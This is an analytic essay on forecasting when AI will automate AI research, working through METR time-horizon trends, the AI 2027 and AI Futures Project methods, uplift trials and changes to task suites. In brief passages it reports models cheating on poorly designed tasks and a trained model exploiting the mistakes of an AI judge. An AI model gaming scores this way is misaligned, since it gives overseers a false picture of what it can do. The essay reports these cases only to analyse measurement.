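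Forecasters account for uncertainty in the inputs by simulation, often called the Monte Carlo method. A computer randomly draws a starting horizon, a doubling time and a threshold from the ranges thought plausible, drawing likelier values more often. It puts the three into the formula and records the resulting date. After thousands of repetitions, the dates form a distribution, from which the forecaster takes a median and an 80% interval, bounded by the 10th and 90th percentiles.

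Such distributions usually have a longer tail on the late side, because the wait is the number of doublings divided by the speed of growth. A doubling time of 131 days means 2.8 doublings a year, so 3.8 doublings take about 16 months. If growth is faster by one doubling a year, the wait falls by four months to 12, but if it is slower by the same amount, the wait rises by nine months to 25. The wait lengthens without limit as growth slows further, and a draw in which growth stops short of the threshold has no crossing date. The early side is bounded because a threshold that no model has reached cannot be crossed before today. The median is therefore a better summary than the mean, which a few very late draws can make years later.

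The estimate for Opus 4.6 works against this pattern because its uncertainty range is skewed upward, reaching 66 hours. The higher values produce earlier dates, which can offset much of the late tail when the threshold is only 3.8 doublings away. When the threshold is more distant, uncertainty about the trend's speed dominates, and the range of dates has a late tail.

Drawing each input separately can also give misleading results, because the starting horizon and the doubling time are estimated from the same data. If a test suite happens to overstate the newest models' abilities, the starting horizon comes out too high and the trend too steep, and both errors make the forecast date too early. If the suite is too easy for all models alike, every horizon is too high but the trend is about right. Independent draws ignore how errors in the two inputs are related. Resampling the underlying test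 results and repeating the whole analysis each time is safer.

### The 2025 extrapolation to month-long tasks

In the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues used the doubling time to forecast when a frontier model would reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, the number of hours a person works in a month. They chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at tasks such as writing large applications and making new scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees finish settling in and begin to produce value for their employer, so a model with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge a job requires, as a new employee does. The paper's forecast was only about software and research tasks, though Ngo's definition covers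 work of all kinds.

They then looked at several sources of error one at a time, and for each applied 10,000 random changes to the data and found the resulting distribution of dates:

- To allow for the limited number of tasks, runs and models, they resampled each of these.
- To allow for their own choices in the analysis, they varied the strength of the regularization and switched the weighting of similar tasks on and off.
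- To allow for errors in the human times, they multiplied the length of every task by its own random factor, based on how much people's actual times had varied.

Errors in individual task times largely cancel out across 170 tasks, but a bias that made all the times too long or all too short would not. This step does not account for such a bias.

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction puts the end of the range at mid-2031. The interval is narrow because the data made a doubling time much longer than eight months look unlikely. If growth followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date would move to 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that estimate because it rested on only seven frontier models.

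The formula roughly reproduces the paper's result. OpenAI's o3, announced in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings below 167 hours. At the paper's long-run rate of 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in December 2028. The paper's date is about half a year later, probably because o3 was well above the long-run trend and the paper extended the fitted line, not the latest point.

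The two-year interval covers only the errors that Kwa and colleagues simulated. It assumes that the trend continues at a constant rate and that results on METR's tasks carry over to real work, and they attributed most of their real uncertainty to those two assumptions. They expected the training of models as agents, and eventually the automation of AI research itself, to speed up the trend, and limits on computing power to slow it down. They were less concerned about errors in the absolute level of the horizons. Even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, they wrote, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that can independently do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In the formula, a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at 207 days per doubling.

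The Opus 4.6 example uses the same threshold as their central estimate but gives a date two years earlier, June 2027. More than half of the difference comes from the starting point. If the horizon doubled every 207 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 167 hours in spring 2028. The shorter doubling time of 131 days accounts for the remaining nine or ten months.

### A comparison with the November 2026 horizons

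On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of time horizons, from the TH2 suite. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

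If a work week is 40 hours, it is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. The 89-day line reaches 40 hours in July 2026, the 131-day line in late September and the 196-day line in January 2027. On the day METR published, the three lines gave about 113, 55 and 33 hours. The first is clearly too high. "About a work week" is too imprecise to choose between the other two, although the reported doubling time of 110 days is evidence against the 196-day line.

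The new results also make the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 hard to believe, because a model that could do 66-hour tasks in February would have been ahead of the models METR described in November. If the two suites measure roughly the same thing, the dates in the right-hand column of the table can be disregarded. All of those dates have also passed with no report of a model at 167 hours.

A working month is 2.1 doublings from the new starting point of 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach it a little over seven months after November 20, in early July 2027. That is close to the June 2027 date in the original example, partly by luck, because the lower starting point and the faster doubling happen to offset each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before METR's results came out, so counting from the release would give a somewhat earlier date. Faisal also notes that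 most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If those estimates were too long by a factor of two, the true horizon would be 20 hours, and it would reach a working month one doubling time later, in the autumn of 2027.

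## Which measure, at what value, marks the threshold?

The dates calculated so far assume that a 50% time horizon of one working month is enough to automate AI research. Other forecasters have proposed thresholds from six weeks to ten years. The AI Futures Project, which based its early forecasts on time horizons, now doubts that a time horizon of any length is enough.

### How long a task, and how reliably?

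People don't seem to have horizons in the way models do, which complicates the obvious choice of threshold, the horizon at which a model equals a person. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that someone who spends twenty years building a company works on one stage at a time and learns new skills along the way, so no particular length marks the limit of human ability. It concedes that nobody really knows which horizon would match human coders. Most people who guess name a number of months.

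Even a forecaster who chooses a one-month horizon may not consider it enough to automate AI research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, treats a one-month horizon at 80% reliability as the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. From there, his median estimate was about two years until AI could do all research engineering, and he allowed another three months to a year and a half until it could do all of AI research. Beyond one month at 80%, he expects a model's horizon to become much less useful for predicting what the model can do in practice.

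The required success rate matters as much as the length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one rate into another. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any success rate p,

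horizon at p = (50% horizon) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 80% the ratio is 0.32, or about a third. This is easy to check, since an agent that gets through three stretches of work with an 80% chance each has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of finishing all three. The table applies the formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours. Its last column gives the extra wait until the horizon at the higher rate also reaches 167 hours, if horizons double every 131 days.

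| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon at that rate | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 54 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 25 hours | 12 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 2.4 hours | 26 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 14 minutes | 41 months |

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve (the Weibull distribution) to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. The ratio in the formula must therefore be raised to the power 1/k, where k is about 0.6 for AI agents. That makes the 80% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about one 1,200th, so the model in the table could do only nine-minute tasks with 99% reliability. METR's logistic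 curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, or a year and a half at 131 days each, and it isn't clear from the data which curve is right. A forecaster who thinks that automation requires 99% reliability therefore has no firm trend to extrapolate.

The threshold may not require a very high success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement to "AI 2027", argue that an AI exactly as good as METR's human testers would score somewhat below 50%, because METR bases its task lengths only on the testers who succeeded. They still set the requirement above 50%, because current models have uneven skills and gain little from extra time on a task they can't do. For models like those of 2025, they might have required 90% or more, but they expected an AI near the threshold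 to be better at planning and at correcting its mistakes. They settled on 80%, partly because METR publishes results for that success rate.

High reliability also matters less when someone can easily check the result and try again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects the 90% horizon to be hours or days rather than months, even for software work of this kind.

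### How "AI 2027" got from a benchmark to a job

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. It must do all the coding that a company's best engineer does, 30 times faster, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

Horizon extension resembles the calculation in the previous section. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will reach the required length. The simulation then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are better than their public ones.

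Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was 1.5 months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. Lifland's was ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real work, timed with the best people under strong incentives, and multiplied that by twenty to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and a job. METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real projects do, and METR's testers were competent but not the best in the world, did not always specialise in the task at hand, and had never seen the code before. However, some of METR's scoring programs are less forgiving than a real employer would be, which is a reason for a smaller multiplier. The upper end of 1,200 years allows for the chance that the difference is enormous, and does not mean that Lifland thought engineers carry out projects that long.

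Lifland's interval spans almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at 4.5 months each. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median in 2027 from this method. One reason is that each gave a large probability (45% for Lifland, 40% for Jurkovic) to superexponential growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. From 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3. These take 45 and 73 months at a constant pace, but only 29 and 37 if the doublings shrink. Any number of shrinking doublings (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + …) takes less than 45 months in total, so even a 1,200-year horizon would arrive before the end of 2028. The choice of threshold then hardly matters to the forecast, which depends heavily on a guess about the shape of the curve.

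The other method, benchmarks and gaps, begins with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the collection of machine-learning problems that METR also uses. A curve fitted to past scores gave a date in 2026. The forecasters then listed what such a model would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

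| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and number of copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

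The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, although medians of skewed distributions don't strictly add, and the model shortens the wait as AI begins to speed up research. Lifland gave this method significantly more weight than horizon extension because it estimates the differences between a benchmark and a job separately, instead of accounting for them all with a longer horizon. This makes disagreements easier to find. For example, FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to reach month-long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but their estimate of the time needed to master working without feedback was three times his. The estimates are still mostly intuition. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and no benchmark existed that could show when AI had closed it.

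Lifland revised both methods within weeks, after outside feedback. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for horizon extension and from December 2028 to March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps, mostly because the new version handled diminishing returns to research better. A note added to the supplement in December 2025 describes a bug in the code that had overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the threshold, which changed the median by about nine months.

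### The AI Futures Model and the trouble with horizons

That month the group replaced both methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before then.

The new model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable model with today's methods. Effective compute grows when companies buy more chips or find better algorithms. The model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It converts the trend in horizons over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends that trend to the horizon its user thinks is required. A simulation of AI research, in which AI takes over a growing share of the coding, then gives the date when a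 company reaches that much effective compute. The user still has to choose the required horizon, as Kokotajlo did when he cut his from three years to one.

The result also depends heavily on whether later doublings of the horizon need less effective compute than earlier ones. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this can by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note and was first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

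Kwa built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon. Its threshold is a share of AI research work that AI can do. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly and people still have to do the rest, research labour becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means a speedup of 1.33 to 2. His median date for 99% automation was in 2032. The model avoids choosing a horizon, but it still needs some other way to relate capability to automation. In Kwa's model, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and he describes his inputs as educated guesses.

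In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed "huge weaknesses" in its use of time horizons. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. One reason to doubt that any does is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. If part of an engineer's job is deciding what to build or judging work that no program can score, a model could master ever longer tasks of METR's kind without being able to do that part. The group kept the horizon method but added two others, based on uplift and revenue.

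### The uplift method

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The group's simplest version of the method takes three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians for them were:

- coding uplift at AI companies today: 2
- time in which (uplift − 1) doubles: 5 months
- uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives: 20

The method subtracts 1 from the uplift because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The remaining extra output grows exponentially, from 1 today to 19 at the threshold. That growth takes 4.25 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 19), or 21 months at five months per doubling, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

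The main advantage is that the threshold affects the date much less. The group's full model gives a threshold of 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by less than four months. Even a threshold of 100 would add only a year. But the other two inputs are harder to estimate, because they depend on how much AI helps people now and how much it helped them a few months ago.

#### How large is uplift today?

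The best-controlled evidence comes from METR's randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These central estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04.

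METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the missing developers and tasks by choosing values that favour a high speedup. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% for the trial as a whole. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The trial's tools were also most of a year old by August 2026, so the trial doesn't rule out an uplift of 2 at AI companies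 by then.

Surveys give higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording. The two differ because people use AI to do things they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who know the trial results, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

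Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in spring 2026. METR suspects that the respondents think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which overstates the gain if they would never have done many of those tasks by hand.

Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and their other work has not sped up, each researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that weights each input by its share.

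Total uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, ranging only from 2.75 to 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other things, so they must be coding about 23 times faster per hour to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they will be spending most of their time on code and need to be only about 5 times faster.

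The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before is weaker. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers seemed to write 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, though the estimate is rough. After correcting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

Kwa's calculation also shows how much the size of the "uplift" depends on what is being measured. In his simplest version, Anthropic's staff write code 8 times faster and get 2.8 times as much research done. Since research also needs computing power, he estimates that the company's overall pace is only about 1.8 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace. The AI Futures Project's threshold of 20 is for coding uplift. If the true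 value were already 8, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2027, and if the value were 23, the Automated Coder would already exist. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 makes sense only if much of the new code is padding or of little use.

#### How fast is uplift growing?

For the doubling time, the AI Futures Project started from Anthropic's surveys, which showed an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The extra output (uplift minus 1) therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

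He argues that although employees may well exaggerate, the doubling time is wrong only if they exaggerate more than they used to. That would be persuasive if Anthropic had asked the same people the same question twice, but the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from a poll of 130 people on the company's chat system. The calculation is also sensitive to the first answer because that answer is so close to 1. If it had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, there would have been one fewer doubling.

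In METR's survey, the same people estimated the value of AI for different years, so their answers can be compared. They put it at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which implies that the amount above 1 doubles every 6.9 months, although they gave the 2025 figure from memory. The table shows the resulting forecasts for the Automated Coder, counting from mid-August 2026 with a threshold of 20.

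| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 6.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | May 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |

The same respondents expected an uplift of only 2.5 in March 2027. At that rate, about one doubling every 20 months, the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2033. Their forecast may be too low, since few of them work at frontier AI companies and people often underestimate exponential growth, but the five-month figure is also uncertain because it comes from a very short and patchy record.

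#### Does an uplift of 20 mean that people are dispensable?

A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that uplift measures how much people achieve with AI, whereas the Automated Coder has to work without them. By Amdahl's law, a company would get an uplift of 20 if AI did 95% of the coding work. If the other 5% were essential and could only be done by people, the company would produce nothing without its engineers.

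The full AI Futures Model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI takes over the last tasks at a definite point. The group thinks it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding task for ever. That seems right in the long run, but an uplift trend measured while people still do part of the work can't show how long the last few per cent of tasks will take to automate.

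### The revenue method

Customers pay for what models can do, so an AI company's revenue should rise with capability. The AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess the leading company's annualised revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder, then use the curve to find the corresponding index score.

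Suppose the threshold is ten times today's revenue (an invented figure). That is 15 points away on the index, which the group estimates is growing by 15 points a year, so reaching it would take one year. But the group expects revenue growth to slow to a factor of five to seven a year, and at that rate a tenfold rise would take 14 to 17 months. Each further factor of ten in the required revenue would add another 14 to 17 months.

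Revenue data are easier to get than honest answers about uplift, but revenue depends on much besides capability. A company can earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by raising its profit margin. A model it keeps for internal use earns nothing directly, even if it does most of the company's coding. The group acknowledges that, even with margins and the division of computing power held constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with the index. It tries to allow for all this when choosing the inputs, so the correction also depends on judgement.

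### How independent are the methods?

The group's three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made his own forecast slightly more confident than the model's.

The agreement among the three dates is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced them. Each method only sets how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The same simulation, with the same assumptions about chips and algorithms, turns that into a date, so an error in the simulation or its assumptions shifts all three dates together. The inputs also come from a few people who already had dates in mind and who influence one another, as when Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time. The group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. It tried not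 to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his uplift inputs.

The 2025 forecasts allow a rough test of whether the method or the forecaster matters more. Lifland's first medians from the horizon-extension and benchmarks-and-gaps methods were 16 months apart, and both of Jurkovic's fell in 2027. When FutureSearch's forecasters put their own estimates into the benchmarks-and-gaps model, their median was January 2032, three years later than Lifland's and more than four years later than Jurkovic's.

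## Would a different set of tasks give a different date?

The time horizons behind these forecasts come from tasks that METR chose, mostly programming problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Different tasks could raise or lower the whole trend line, or change its slope.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 gives a first idea of how much the tasks matter. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The models had not changed, so the differences in the table come mainly from the tasks and from random noise between runs.

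| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models have shorter horizons on TH1.1 than on TH1, and newer models have longer ones, so the trend line is steeper. Over the 32 months from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 (5.7 doublings) and 91-fold on TH1.1 (6.5 doublings). The fitted doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for all models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those since 2024. If a forecaster starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and assumes that automating AI research requires a horizon of one working month, changing the doubling time from 165 to 131 days moves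 the forecast about four months earlier, from late October 2027 to June 2027.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old estimates. The changes to later models' estimates were also small compared with the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. But a straight line now fits the points slightly less well. On TH1, the doubling time since 2023 was 16% shorter than the whole-period figure, and on TH1.1 it is a third shorter. The apparent speedup therefore depends partly on which tasks METR used.

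METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for what to include. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes what to expect from a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

The re-analysis by Nguyen and Fithian suggests that some of the steepening occurs because both versions of GPT-4 fall in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in a model's measured ability changes its horizon a lot. The drop in the March version's horizon accounts for about four fifths of the extra growth between that version and Opus 4.5.

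Removing tasks can have less effect than adding them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, found that without the 66 one-step tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

### Horizons in other fields

All these tasks still involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether other fields follow similar trends by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics contests, programming, operating a computer, driving a car and answering questions about videos.

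METR ran almost no new tests for this. It fitted its usual curve to published benchmark results that were broken down by task or difficulty level. If only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tried this second method on its own suite, the horizons were within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%. Estimates of how long tasks take humans were often rougher. For one set of contest problems, Thomas Kwa estimated how long a student should spend on each of the 15 questions in a three-hour exam.

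On science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, so its trend was not unique to its tasks.

Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer, for instance clicking through a website to change a setting, although they grew at a similar rate. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks might explain part of the gap. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them. But models were also far behind on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

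Self-driving improved much more slowly. In METR's analysis of Tesla's driving software, the time between failures doubled only about every 20 months.

METR could not calculate a meaningful time horizon for video, because time horizons only make sense where longer tasks are reliably harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its score would not fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. A question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it, so answering it does not necessarily take more steps.

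METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It expected horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and warned that AI is relatively strong in most of the fields it studied. Computer use was the only field in the study with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether fields where AI is weak usually catch up or stagnate.

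The level of measured time horizons also depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. *WeirdML time horizons* applied the method to the WeirdML benchmark, using estimated times for a median AI researcher working without AI. A single curve fitted the models from June 2023 to February 2026 well. METR let its human testers use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. People finish faster with AI help, so the tasks count as shorter and the same model gets a lower time horizon.

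### Messier tasks and stricter judges

Real research is messier than most test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether the agent can undo a mistake and whether the environment changes while it works. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks than the time humans took would alone predict, but they improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. This is some of the best evidence that messiness lowers the trend line without flattening it. However, the tasks covered only the tidier half of the messiness scale, and a program could score even the messiest of them.

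METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that most tasks that take people months involve collaboration, but no task in METR's suite requires a back-and-forth conversation with a person. The suite therefore can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do an employee's three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

How the work is judged matters too. In follow-up research, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of scoring it with an automatic test. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

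If maintainers rejected half of a model's passing solutions at every task length, the model would have no 50% horizon, rather than one half as long. A model that passes the tests on 80% of one-hour tasks, for example, would produce acceptable work on only 40% of them. To reach 50% at any task length, it would have to pass the tests on every task of that length, and the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%.

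That calculation understates the models' abilities. Maintainers also reject some human work, and a programmer may need only a few minutes to fix code that breaks the project's conventions. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, time horizons based on human scoring would rise faster than those on METR's chart, at least for a while.

### The TH2 suite

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 suite, TH2, includes longer tasks and open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. Growth remained exponential on the tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days). This is between the TH1.1 doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023.

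The slope on TH2 is less certain than it was on the older suites because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times are estimates. In TH1.1, the estimates were concentrated among the long tasks, which mainly determine the horizons of the newest models. If this is also true of TH2 and the estimates are twice as long as they should be, the newest models' horizons are overstated by one doubling. Six measured doublings over 660 days would then really be five, and the doubling time would be 132 days instead of 110.

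Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, which METR's researchers then scored. This is real AI research. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it, and no program can check whether the idea is good. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

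METR nevertheless rated the designs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models it rated a year earlier. Apparently a design can be slightly above METR's bar and still not be one that its researchers would use.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy is far from machine learning, but the head of a research team also has to tell good arguments from bad ones when no experiment has settled the question.

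These results cannot be plotted on the time-horizon chart, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is not measured in hours and so gives no doubling time. TH2 also has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of TH2's developers, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects its trends to remain difficult to establish. METR therefore has only a rough impression of the trend for work that models do badly, although it has a precise one for work they do well.

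### Why are tasks that a program can score easier to train on?

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. The developer gives a model a problem, lets it try many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make what worked more likely. This takes a huge number of scores, but when a program can run the code and check the result, each score costs almost nothing and is ready within seconds.

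Suppose instead that the problem is choosing a research direction. The results may take months, and even then experts may disagree about whether the choice was good. A company could ask people to score the proposals, but that is slow and expensive. It could use another model as the judge, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Benchmark designers also need tasks that can be scored cheaply, quickly and consistently, so they tend to pick ones that developers can use for reinforcement learning too. In its cross-domain study, METR therefore expects all benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. It adds that researchers may tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon, which would bias the observed trends upwards.

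*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that applying METR's logistic formula to tasks developers are trying to improve on almost automatically produces a steady doubling time. The formula alone can't produce one, because it contains no release dates. But if companies train for this kind of task, the doubling time shows how fast models improve when their developers try hard and can easily measure success.

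Some evidence suggests that this focus affects the rate of progress as well as the level of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on a version of WeirdML without external tools, which recent training has not focused on. This comparison is weak because Epoch had only about one year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and could easily have missed a change.

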